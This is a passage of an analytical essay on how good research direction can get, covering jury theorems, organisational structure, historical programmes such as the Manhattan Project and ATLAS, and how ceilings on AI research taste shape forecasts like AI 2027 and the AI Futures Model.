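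Experience doesn't always bring people close to the best possible judgment. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had plenty of chances to learn but often ignored important facts about players and gave too much weight to their looks. More years of watching players the same way probably wouldn't have helped. Research directors could have similar habits, such as trusting someone because they speak fluently.

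For research directors, though, the evidence for a limit on how fast they learn is much stronger than the evidence for a limit on how skilled they could become. Directors see too few projects in a career to tell which of two rules for directing research works better, even when the difference is fairly large. Nobody has given them several careers' worth of clear feedback to see where their skill levels off.

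Slow learning and limited ability have much the same effect on one person, because she has only one career. But quicker experiments and shared records would greatly help someone limited by slow learning, and would do little for someone already at the limit of her ability. An AI director could learn from thousands of projects at once, but if each project takes ten years, it would also have to wait ten years for the results.

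## How large organisations direct research beyond one person's reach

A laboratory head has only one career to learn from, but she can share the work of directing. She can ask several people the same question and combine their answers, which cancels some of their mistakes. She can also give people different questions to settle alone, which saves her time and draws on knowledge she lacks.

### Pooling judgments

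Suppose three reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time about whether a proposal deserves funding, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. If every judge is right more often than wrong and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

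A majority vote by fourteen judges of the same accuracy is right 93.8 per cent of the time, according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). That figure is an average over all possible vote splits. When the judges split eight to six, the majority is right only 84.5 per cent of the time. Two judges who agree are just as likely to be right, because only the margin matters when judges are independent and equally accurate. It therefore helps a director to know by what margin her panel backed a proposal.

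Pooling helps less when reviewers share mistakes. If all three reviewers repeat one influential colleague's verdict half the time, and that colleague is also right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 74.2 per cent of the time. A panel like this can't exceed 85 per cent, however large it is, because half the time it contains only one opinion. The political scientist Krishna Ladha studied such cases in the 1990s, and *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises his results. A majority can still beat the average voter when votes are correlated, but strong correlation can keep it from approaching certainty no matter how many people vote. A panel's accuracy can't be worked out from how often pairs of reviewers agree, because different patterns of shared error can produce the same pairwise correlations.

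The average quality of the judges isn't enough to predict how often a group will be right either. *More, better or different?* (2024) cites a theorem about three jurors who are right 70 per cent of the time on average. The best such jury has two members who are always right and one who is right only 10 per cent of the time, so its majority verdict is never wrong.

A majority vote is less reliable than a single judge on questions that most judges get wrong. If each reviewer independently recognises a good but very novel proposal only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three will recognise it 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of a very large panel almost never will. This may be a danger in practice, because reviewers do seem to mark down the most novel proposals, as Boudreau and colleagues found.

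Funders more often average scores than count votes. In the earlier example, averaging an unlimited number of reviews raised validity from 0.2 to 0.4. Five reviewers would reach about 0.32, and twenty would reach 0.37. After the first few reviewers, a funder who wants better choices needs reviewers who make different mistakes, or better information for the ones she has.

### One approval or two

An organisation can err by approving a bad project or rejecting a good one, and its structure affects which it does more often. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two extreme structures. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a junior evaluator approves it and then a senior one does too. In what they call a polyarchy, two evaluators work separately and either can approve a project.

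Suppose 30 of the laboratory head's 100 proposals are good, and each evaluator approves 70 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones.

| Who has to approve | Good projects funded, of 30 | Bad projects funded, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 27.3 | 35.7 |
| A majority of three | 23.5 | 15.1 |

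The hierarchy does best of the four if a good project gains less than a bad one loses. The polyarchy does best if a good project gains more than about 5.4 times what a bad one loses, and the majority of three does best in between. Research may often exceed that 5.4 ratio, because a failed project loses little more than its grant and a few successes are worth many times the median. This strengthens part of Polanyi's case against central direction, since separate funders who can each back what the others reject will miss fewer of those successes.

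However, the polyarchy in the table funds 63 projects, and the laboratory head can afford ten. To stay within that budget, each evaluator would have to be far stricter, and much of the polyarchy's advantage might disappear. Evaluation also costs money. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) included this cost in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* when they worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree.

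### Sending only the hard problems upwards

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano showed how delegation makes scarce expertise go further. In his model, workers learn to solve the most common problems. They pass the problems they can't solve to a manager who knows more, and he passes on the ones he can't solve. The most knowledgeable people therefore spend their time on problems that nobody else could solve, and nobody has to sort the problems in advance.

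Suppose each researcher in a large laboratory meets five problems a week, solves four and takes the fifth to a manager. The manager spends two hours on each problem he receives, so he can support 20 researchers in a 40-hour week. If he solves 16 of their 20 problems, he sends four a week to the director, who also spends two hours on each. She can support five such managers and, through them, 100 researchers. Those researchers meet 500 problems a week, of which the director could have dealt with only 20 alone.

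Training the researchers extends her reach further. If they solved nine problems in ten themselves, and managers still answered four fifths of the rest, she could support 200 researchers without working longer.

In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg review research that uses models of this kind and report that early empirical studies have confirmed many of the models' main implications. Most of the work they survey is about wages, trade and the growth of firms, so it is only indirect evidence that the models apply to science.

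Research also fits poorly with the model's assumption that people know when they have failed to solve a problem. A mechanic can tell that the engine still won't start, but a student who puts an odd measurement down to contamination thinks she has solved the problem. If it was really a discovery, the question never reaches the person who would have recognised it. The system also does little to help when two teams each have half of an important result, because neither team has a problem to send up.

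### Losing intentions on the way down

Instructions change as they pass from person to person, and so do reports on their way up. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson called the combined damage "control loss" and thought it was the basic reason why firms cannot grow without limit. He relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from a picture of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reproduces much of Williamson's argument.

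If each handover preserves a fraction a of what a superior wants, and the organisation has n levels, then

share of the director's intentions carried out = a^(n−1).

With 90 per cent preserved at each of five handovers, which means six levels, 59 per cent arrives.

Adding levels can still get more done in total. If every manager has five subordinates, one more level multiplies the workforce by five and the work that serves the director's aims by 4.5. But control loss raises the cost of each useful piece of work, and eventually another level costs more than it brings in.

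A director can reduce the loss by having fewer levels of management. If each handover is 90 per cent accurate and each manager has five subordinates, instructions to 625 researchers pass through four handovers and 66 per cent of the content arrives. With 25 subordinates per manager, there are only two handovers and 81 per cent arrives. But busier managers explain things less well, and if accuracy fell to 81 per cent per handover, the flatter organisation would lose its advantage.

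Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. They argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a completely stable environment and even without a hierarchy. They base this on a simulation of how communication deteriorates, so the conclusion depends on what they assume about repairs. They reject an earlier suggestion that monitoring can keep the errors in check, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than the original. But a research director can avoid relying on a bad copy by visiting the lab, asking for the raw data, or sending everyone the same written plan. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates other remedies, including mentoring and a second line of reporting, in organisations with three to 11 levels.

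Williamson's formula also counts every departure from the director's wishes as a loss. In research, the person doing the work often knows something the director doesn't, so some of the departures counted in the 41 per cent loss may improve the research.

### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves took charge of the American atomic bomb programme in the autumn of 1942. That October he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of fissionable material a bomb would need. They told him their estimate was correct within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anything between ten and a thousand guests.

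*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the Manhattan Project's leaders coped with uncertainty by funding rival methods at the same time. Groves and the senior science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant backed two explosives, uranium-235 and plutonium, and two ways of separating the uranium. Conant had warned that whoever dropped a method early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, Robert Oppenheimer put most of the effort into a gun that would fire one piece of fissionable material at another. He assigned a small group to study implosion, in which explosives crush a core from all sides, and a smaller group to study the fusion bomb.

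The value of extra routes falls quickly. If each route has an independent 40 per cent chance of working, two routes give a 64 per cent chance that at least one will work, three give 78 per cent and four 87 per cent. Economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, similarly concluded that adding routes beyond three or four gained little.

In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate measured in earlier samples. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, the chain reaction would start before the pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. This left the project with no workable design for the plutonium it would soon have. The gun design could still use uranium, but no separation plant was producing any that was enriched enough.

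The laboratory gave up on the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944. The next day Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that, for a month, they should wind the work down so that it could be restarted quickly if the measurements proved wrong. He then rebuilt the laboratory around implosion. Robert Bacher's new G Division studied how implosion worked and designed the core, and George Kistiakowsky's X Division developed the explosives. According to *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), nobody had an approved design for either the explosive or the mechanical parts when the reorganisation took effect on 14 August. The laboratory settled on a design in early 1945. Oppenheimer set up the Cowpuncher Committee to drive the work towards a test. According to the US Department of Energy, he assigned Bacher, Kistiakowsky and Samuel Allison to it, among others. The test succeeded on 16 July 1945.

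Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people who could see the whole programme. They made the decisions that no single team could make, such as moving most of Los Alamos from one design to another, and left the detailed research to specialists. According to the official history, work this difficult needed close integration, and therefore also decentralisation and mutual trust. Los Alamos scientists insisted on talking freely across groups, despite the usual military practice of telling people only what they needed to know, and held a weekly colloquium for all the scientific staff. Groves thought the colloquium did more for morale than for information.

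Coordination between sites was weaker. Charles Thomas, a research director from the chemical company Monsanto, kept the chemists at several laboratories in touch and settled their claims on scarce materials. But nobody had the authority to move people between laboratories, and Hawkins and colleagues call the resulting staff shortages almost insurmountable.

Some of the project's luck came from people its leaders had overlooked. According to the Department of Energy, the chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium from a reactor would probably contain the isotope that made the gun design unworkable. Even so, the head of ordnance gave implosion low priority, and its first champion, Seth Neddermeyer, worked in relative obscurity until the mathematician John von Neumann visited in late 1943 and convinced Oppenheimer of its promise. The leaders had also discarded a method of separating uranium,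 called thermal diffusion, at the start, but Philip Abelson kept developing it for the Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested feeding its slightly enriched product into the other plants, and Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's equipment. Lenfle thinks combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route. This illustrates the benefit of Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, since thermal diffusion survived only because a second organisation could approve what the first had rejected.

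The Manhattan Project is strong evidence that an organisation can succeed when its leaders can't predict which approach will work. It succeeded by funding several approaches. A director with better foresight might have started serious work on implosion a year earlier and saved much of the money spent on the plutonium gun.

Other factors could also explain the project's success. It had almost unlimited money, the president's support and an unusual concentration of talent, and its members feared that Germany would build a bomb first. It was clear what would count as success, and physicists had already published the main facts about fission. Lenfle argues that the wartime setting doesn't undermine his conclusions about how to manage parallel routes. The setting matters more for conclusions about directors' skill, because people who can afford to build nearly everything have less need to choose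 well.

### DARPA's programme managers

DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, relies far more on individual judgment. Its programme managers usually come from universities, companies or the armed forces and stay for only a few years. Each proposes a problem and, once the agency's leaders approve the programme, picks outside teams to work on it, follows their progress and can move money away from those that fall behind. In the early 1960s J. C. R. Licklider used this freedom to fund interactive computing when most people still thought of computers as calculating machines. His successors at the same office built the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet.

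These managers make the decisions, but much of the knowledge they rely on comes from the field. Erica Fuchs, in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010), found that they picked up emerging ideas from researchers, introduced people working on related problems, and brought in others to check whether a direction was sound.

DARPA corrects mistakes partly through turnover. A new manager's reputation doesn't depend on her predecessor's programmes, so she can end them more easily. But the people who learned most from a failure also leave.

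Managers with this much discretion can back proposals that a panel would reject on their average score. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied ARPA-E, an American energy agency modelled on DARPA, in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018). The agency's programme directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. This preference resembles the polyarchy, where one approval is enough, but it doesn't show that the directors could tell which controversial proposals would succeed.

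DARPA therefore leaves each programme subject to one person's limits and compensates by running many programmes. It is hard to say how accurate its managers' judgements are, because they also had generous budgets, a military customer willing to buy early versions, and, in computing, hardware that was improving quickly regardless of their decisions. Licklider also chose a field in which there was little competition for the best researchers. Histories of the agency concentrate on the ARPANET and a few other successes, and say much less about the hundreds of programmes that failed.

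### The ATLAS collaboration

ATLAS is one of the two large general-purpose detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva. About 3,000 scientists belong to the collaboration that runs it. The collaboration's leaders cannot give most of them orders, because universities and institutes in dozens of countries employ them and build parts of the detector.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina observed physicists at CERN while they were still planning ATLAS, and described how they worked in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). A spokesperson represented the collaboration and tried to build agreement, but had little power to command. Groups took responsibility for pieces of equipment and kept everyone else informed through constant meetings and reports. Groups with rival designs for the same component tested them against each other and reported to panels of colleagues. Physicists also learned through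 conversation whose results they could rely on. In her account, knowledge about the experiment belonged to the collaboration as a whole, and no single member could have held it all.

To correct errors, the collaboration has members who did not work on an analysis review it before publication. CERN also runs a second detector, CMS, whose team works separately. In 2012 both teams announced that they had found the Higgs boson. But independent teams can still both get misleading results. In December 2015 both reported hints of an unexpected new particle, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. The hints vanished when more data came in the following year. Neither team had judged badly or claimed a discovery. Chance had produced a similar bump in both sets of data, and only data from more collisions could show this.

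ATLAS is evidence against Kaldor's view that a single mind has to do the coordinating, because thousands of people kept a very complicated project consistent for decades without one. Coordination was easier in physics than it would be in other fields, though. Theory predicts in detail what a detector should record, so rival groups could settle many arguments with a calculation or a test. Dissatisfied groups also had good reason to stay and compromise, because only one collider in the world could do the work.

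The ATLAS collaboration also did not have to choose its main problem, because physicists had proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and governments had paid for a machine that could find it. ATLAS is evidence that coordination can go far beyond one person's reach, but it provides little evidence about whether a group that size could agree on what to look for in a field with no such theory.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

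In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer, meant to reason, converse and translate between languages. Kazuhiro Fuchi led its central institute, which borrowed young researchers from the country's main electronics companies and government laboratories. Early on, the planners committed the programme to logic programming, in which people give the machine facts and rules and it works out what follows. Companies built special hardware with many processors working in parallel to run such programs.

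The programme produced working parallel machines and trained a generation of researchers, but it did not build a computer that could hold an ordinary conversation, and industry made little use of its results. By the time it ended, general-purpose computers had become so fast and cheap that its special hardware offered few advantages.

Fuchi's programme ran in three stages, which gave it chances to change course, but it kept its central bet throughout. Several companies took part, but they were all building versions of one idea, so they added staff without much independent judgment. One could argue, by contrast with the Manhattan Project, that the ministry might have caught the mistake if it had paid for three different approaches.

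DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, started in 1983 partly in response to Japan, makes that explanation less convincing. The programme, described in Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of the same name, worked through programme managers and outside contractors and supported a wider range of technologies, but it also fell well short of machine intelligence. Since the two programmes had such different structures and missed similar targets, the most likely reason is that nobody knew enough to reach them.

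They could still have all missed the same thing. Most specialists in both countries then believed that intelligent machines would need large stores of rules written by people. Later systems learned from data instead, using neural networks that a minority of researchers were already studying in the 1980s. The Fifth Generation's planners chose the wrong method, and a director with perfect foresight would have given those researchers more money. She would still have missed the ten-year target. The computers and data of 1992 were far too limited for what neural networks eventually did, so the better method would have shown results only long after the programme closed.

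### How far organisations raise the ceiling

Three of these four programmes are famous because they produced something remarkable, which makes them poor guides to how to direct research well. Suppose nine out of ten ambitious programmes give their leaders wide discretion, and that this makes no difference to the outcome. A historian who studied only the successes would find wide discretion in nine out of ten of them and might easily mistake it for the cause. To find out whether it helped, the historian would also have to study the failures, including those nobody wrote about.

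With that caution, we can learn most from the programmes about the limits of one person's knowledge and time. Nobody at Los Alamos had mastered all three of hydrodynamics, plutonium chemistry and electronics, and nobody at ATLAS understands every part of the detector. When work can be divided into parts, delegation nearly removes the ceiling that these individual limits would set.

Foresight is harder to improve. Sah (1991) compares organisations to machines with unreliable parts. Engineers have proved that unreliable components, suitably connected, can make a completely reliable system. But the proof assumes an infinite number of components, which Sah points out would cost an infinite amount. It also assumes that the components fail independently, whereas reviewers who trained in the same field and read the same journals will often make the same mistakes.

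Large organisations can also lose what they gain from pooling judgements when they carry out decisions. In the earlier example, pooling five reviewers' scores raised validity from 0.2 to about 0.32, so a director who follows their advice gains 58 per cent more from selection than one reviewer acting alone. Suppose that she then passes her choices down a chain of managers, that each handover loses 10 per cent of her remaining gain from selection, and that the lone reviewer loses nothing. After four handovers she is only 4 per cent ahead of the lone reviewer, and after five she is behind.

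An organisation can't divide some decisions. Lenfle concludes that a project with parallel routes needs a powerful central management that understands how the routes relate to each other and can shift resources between them. At Los Alamos in July 1944, very few people filled this role. Their limits still mattered, but they could concentrate on a few large decisions because others had made the rest. The example of ATLAS suggests that a collective can make even these decisions when theory and tests give it a shared way to settle disputes.

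Large organisations have far more knowledge and time than one person, but they are less of an improvement at judging which research will succeed. They are still limited partly by the effort of coordination and partly by mistakes that everyone shares. Merging organisations to reduce that effort can make shared mistakes more dangerous, because outsiders often keep working on ideas that others have rejected. If Groves had taken over Abelson's work for the Navy in 1942 and closed it down as a duplicate, Oppenheimer would have had no working method to turn to in 1944.

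## How forecasts of AI progress depend on the ceiling

Forecasters of AI progress have to decide how good research direction can get. Their estimates range from almost no room for improvement to a thousandfold improvement or more, and very little measurement supports any of them.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland published their forecast in April 2025 alongside AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research. They imagine a series of AI systems and guess how much faster each would make software progress, compared with people working without AI.

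| System | What it can do | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Codes as well as the best engineer, but faster and in many copies | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also matches the best human researcher at choosing experiments | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the distance, on a logarithmic scale, that separates the best from the median | 250 times |
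| Artificial superintelligence | Has a similar lead at every cognitive task | 2,000 times |

The jump from 25 to 250 comes from better research taste. To estimate its size, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies, one where everyone is as good as the company's best person and one where everyone is as good as its median person. The median answer from eight people was that the first would progress 6.25 times as fast, with a factor of 3.25 coming from the choice of experiments. A superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best person, which gives an increase of 3.25 × 3.25, or about tenfold.

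Eight friends are a very small sample, and none of them had seen a company made up entirely of its best people. They may also have credited the best researchers with the output of their bigger teams. In Lucas's model of firms, doing so makes small differences in talent look large.

The figure of 25 is no better supported. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways a superhuman researcher could speed up research and multiplied their guesses for each, which gave 417. They thought this was too high. Two methods based on surveys gave 26 and 24, and they took this agreement as a reason to trust the lower figure. But both methods use the same factor of 2.5, from the survey of eight, for making everyone as good as the best researcher, so the two results are not independent.

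One of the two methods also discounts for blind spots. Human colleagues differ, so one may notice what another has missed, whereas copies of one AI system would tend to miss the same things. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that these shared blind spots would multiply research speed by between about 0.3 and 0.95. For copies that only write code, they put the factor between 0.8 and 1. The larger discount for researchers makes sense, because a test will often expose a bug that every copy overlooked, but no comparable test would show that every copy had rejected a good project.

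The forecast depends heavily on the two later jumps. By its median estimates, people working without AI help on fixed hardware would need 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, and another 95 years to reach superintelligence. With the multiplier climbing from 25 to 2,000, those 114 years of research take less than six months. If taste could not rise above the best human's and the multiplier stayed at 25, the same amount of research would take about four and a half years. And if no researcher can be far better than the best human, that research could not produce the superintelligent researcher the forecast predicts.

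### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which gives research taste an explicit place in the equations. Human taste follows a lognormal distribution. The median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model then combines taste with experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute:

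research effort = taste × experiment throughput.

Software efficiency, S, grows according to

yearly increase in S = S^(1−β) × research effort,

where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is 0, constant effort keeps S growing at a constant percentage rate. When β is 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage rate falls as S rises.

Better software makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems have better taste. Suppose taste doubles m times whenever capability doubles, while hardware and throughput stay fixed. Doubling S then multiplies research effort by 2^m, while maintaining the previous growth rate requires 2^β times as much effort. If m is greater than β, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even though only taste has improved. The group calls this a taste-only singularity.

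With Lifland's settings, it happens in 38 per cent of the model's simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes about 20 per cent longer than the last if only taste improves. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took only about 70 per cent as long. Most of the change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI systems gain taste, based on how quickly they have moved through the human range on other measures.

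That history may be a poor guide, because on many of those tasks the systems could practise with quick, clear feedback, which is scarce for research taste. The model also treats taste as an ability that grows with general capability. If researchers acquire taste mainly by seeing how experiments turn out, a fixed supply of experiments would limit how much taste they could acquire, and m would be lower than the model assumes.

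The model also has an upper limit on taste. Taste rises almost exponentially with each standard deviation around the human range, then more slowly as it nears the limit. The group reports that such limits usually have little effect on when the model reaches superintelligence. This is partly because the milestones are close to the human range. A superintelligent AI researcher is about 9.3 standard deviations above the median researcher, which corresponds to a taste about 14 times the best human's. A limit hundreds of times the best human's taste would be too high to matter by then, but a limit of five times would make the milestone unreachable.

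### Testing the thousandfold claim

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that there is room for at least a 1,000-fold improvement in choosing experiments, because they see no sharp fall in returns at the top of the human range and have no reason to think that humans are near the limits of general intelligence.

To estimate a number, they use Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. They guess that the unexplored part of the range of taste is about as long as the part we can see. On this view, a thousand Earths, or a million, would contain a person about ten times as good as today's best, and designed minds could be much better still. They call this highly speculative.

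The group's later model doesn't support the first step. If there are 1,000 relevant researchers on Earth, the best is at about the 99.9th percentile. A million Earths would have a billion of them, and the best would be about six standard deviations above the median. On the model's curve, that person would be 3.4 times as good as today's best, and finding someone ten times as good would take more than 100 trillion Earths.

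The curve is a guess beyond the range of actual researchers. A taste nine standard deviations above the median would be about 45, or 12 times the best human's. A taste 1,000 times the best human's would be more than 19 standard deviations above the median. No human population could be large enough to contain such a person, so the claim depends almost entirely on what designed minds could do.

The group looked for flattening near the top of the human range. It asked 12 people to compare the top researchers with those at the 90th percentile and at the median, then calculated how much taste rises with each standard deviation. For the median respondent, the rise per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times the average between the median and the top, assuming a population of 1,000 researchers. With a population of 100, it was 0.95. Flattening would have produced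 a lower ratio. For example, the ratio would have been about 0.5 if the 90th-percentile researcher had 2.5 times the median researcher's taste and the best researcher had only 1.5 times the 90th-percentile researcher's.

Twelve people's impressions are weak evidence even about human researchers. Someone who assumes that each step up in talent multiplies results by a similar amount will give answers with a ratio near 1, whether or not the assumption is true. The impressions also vary widely. In the model, the best researcher has about 2.2 times the taste of someone at the 90th percentile, far below the tenfold difference others have suggested. And we can't infer from a steady rise up to the best human where the rise stops.

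Another test uses the earlier formula for choosing among projects of uneven value to compare a judge who has perfect foresight with one whose validity is 0.3. If each picks a project they rate 2.5 standard deviations above average, the perfect judge's project is worth at most 5.4 times as much on average, however unevenly value is spread. A 1,000-fold difference would require each judge to pick the project they rated highest among about five million. The standard deviation of the logarithm of value would also have to be nearly 4, compared with about 1.4 for citations to NIH grants.

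A research director picks a problem, then an approach, then an experiment, and then decides what the result means. If better judgment improved the value of each choice 5.4-fold and the gains multiplied, the total would be more than 800-fold. They would multiply fully only if making one improvement didn't reduce the value of the others. A director who had picked an excellent problem might gain less from also picking the best approach, because several approaches would work. A better mind could also think of ideas that no human had proposed. There could therefore be room for a thousandfold improvement, but only if several stages offered large gains that didn't overlap much.

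Research also requires a minimum number of experiments. Suppose the answer is one of about a million equally likely possibilities, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Even a perfect experimenter needs about 20 experiments, since each can at best halve the number of possibilities. A human who needs 200 could improve by a factor of ten at most. If a quarter of the results are wrong at random, the minimum rises to about 106, and the human is already within a factor of two of it. An AI system could get below that minimum only by using existing evidence to rule out more of the possibilities beforehand. The room for improvement therefore depends on how much unused information past results contain, which nobody has measured.

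### What a cap does to the growth of software

In the AI Futures equations, a cap on taste ends a taste-only singularity at a definite point. This example uses β = 1 and m = 1.2, with fixed experiment throughput and an AI system that has just matched the best human. The headroom, H, is the cap divided by the best human's taste. Taste is proportional to S^1.2, so it reaches the cap when S has grown by a factor of H^(1/1.2). The table assumes that the first doubling of S would take a year without a cap.

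| Headroom | Growth in software before acceleration ends | Time taken | Growth rate at the peak, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 10 months | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 7 times | 2.5 years | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 46 times | 4.1 years | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 316 times | 5.3 years | 3.2 times |

Without a cap, S would become infinite after 7.7 years. A cap slows growth because research effort stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find. With tenfold headroom, the first three doublings after the cap is reached take about 13 months, 25 months, and more than four years.

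The last column is perhaps the most surprising, because a thousandfold improvement in taste only about triples the growth rate. The rest of the improvement goes into keeping up with harder problems. In general the peak growth rate, compared with the start, is

H^(1 − β/m),

so the ratio of β to m matters as much as the headroom does. In the AI 2027 forecast, doublings shortened about as fast as they would if m were twice β. Tenfold headroom would then raise the growth rate about 3.2-fold, as much as a thousandfold headroom does when m is 1.2. A thousandfold headroom would raise it about 32-fold.

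When m is less than β, the cap matters much less. The group's formula for its median case implies that m is about 0.25 and β about 0.32. At those values, software has to improve roughly 10,000-fold for taste to become ten times better, and about a trillionfold for it to become 1,000 times better. Growth would already have fallen to about half its initial rate by the time a tenfold cap took effect, so the cap would make growth fall faster rather than ending an acceleration.

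Software has its own limits, which AI progress could reach before any ceiling on research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that GATE, an economic model of AI from the research institute Epoch AI, by default limits improvement in software efficiency to 10,000-fold. They consider this far too low. An earlier model by Tom Davidson allows a trillionfold improvement. If GATE's limit is right and taste rises as slowly as in the median case, software would reach its limit at about the time taste reached ten times the best human's, and any room for taste to improve further would make no difference.

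Two forecasters who both think taste rises slowly with capability could therefore make nearly the same forecast, even if one puts the headroom at ten and the other at 1,000. Their disagreement becomes important if they think taste rises quickly. In 17 per cent of the group's simulations, doublings shorten at least as fast as they did in the AI 2027 forecast, and in those simulations the headroom determines how long the explosion lasts.

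### The case for a low ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for a low ceiling in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI can far outperform people at chess, but think that few real-world tasks are like chess in this respect. In many tasks, they say, people are already close to the best possible performance, and most of the remaining error is due to chance. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, especially if those people work in teams and use simple software. They also argue that biology doesn't fix human ability, because people keep extending it with tools.

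In the terms used for the laboratory head, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the organisational ceiling for such tasks is already close to the task ceiling. This claim is stronger than saying that people have no natural limits, and it would apply to any mind.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use chess to argue the opposite. They say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never be as good as the top engines, so a better kind of mind can do things that a lesser one can't, however hard it works. But a chess engine has the exact rules of the game and can use them to simulate millions of positions, which a laboratory head can't do with a cell culture. Machine learning researchers are somewhere in between, since small experiments are cheap but often don't predict the results of large ones.

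Elections aren't a close match for AI research either, because a research director can order an experiment that removes her uncertainty, while a forecaster can't rerun an election with a different candidate. In Jaffe and Sherburn's repeated machine-learning experiments, chance accounted for only about a third of a simple forecast's error. That leaves room for better forecasts, although nobody knows whether the same is true of larger decisions, such as which kind of system to build next.

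As in the earlier examples of selection, even if the ceiling on accuracy in choosing projects is low, the ceiling on results can also be higher when a few projects are worth far more than the rest. But the gain from a single choice is still far below a thousandfold.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect a more powerful mind to have less of an advantage when it plans years ahead. They compare this to weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple rule for tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until both do little better than the seasonal average. They add that people could use AI tools for the short-term parts of a problem and make the long-term decisions themselves without losing much.

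Some invented validities illustrate how this would affect research. For a one-week experiment, the best human judge might reach 0.5 and the best possible judge 0.9. For a ten-year programme, the figures might be 0.3 and 0.35. An AI director would then help a great deal in choosing this week's experiments but hardly at all in choosing the programme.

The usual reply is that better short-term decisions add up to a better long-term outcome, because a director can choose an experiment, look at the result and choose again without having to foresee ten years at once. This reply is strongest for AI research, where results often arrive within days or weeks. It is weaker for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as building special hardware for one method, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did. It also fails when every short-term result looks encouraging but the approach never achieves its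 goal.

Barak and Edelman's argument also depends on the human director understanding the short-term advice well enough to use it. If AI systems ran thousands of experiments a week, people might make the long-term decisions in name only and follow whatever summary they received.

### Bottlenecks outside the director's control

Benjamin Jones argues in his work on the marginal returns to intelligence that even a research director far better than any human might speed up research only a little. In a simple version of his argument, AI does 80 per cent of the tasks in a research project, measured by the time they take, and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does its share ten times as fast, the project goes 3.6 times as fast. Doubling the AI's speed again raises that only to 4.2 times, and however fast the AI becomes, the time people need for their share keeps the project from going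 more than five times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that choosing experiments is different from doing a task faster. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, a system that picked experiments three times as valuable would still triple progress. This is correct as long as better experiments exist. In Jones's terms, such a system would make the slow tasks more valuable instead of waiting for them.

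This reply has a limit, because good judgment can reduce the number of experiments a project needs but can't eliminate them. Suppose the robot factory described earlier needs ten rounds of improvement, each taking three months, for a total of two and a half years. Extra staff can't shorten that, but a director who chose the changes better might need only five rounds, which would halve the time. Even a director who got everything right the first time would need one three-month round to find out, so even if taste could improve a thousandfold, the project would go at most ten times faster.

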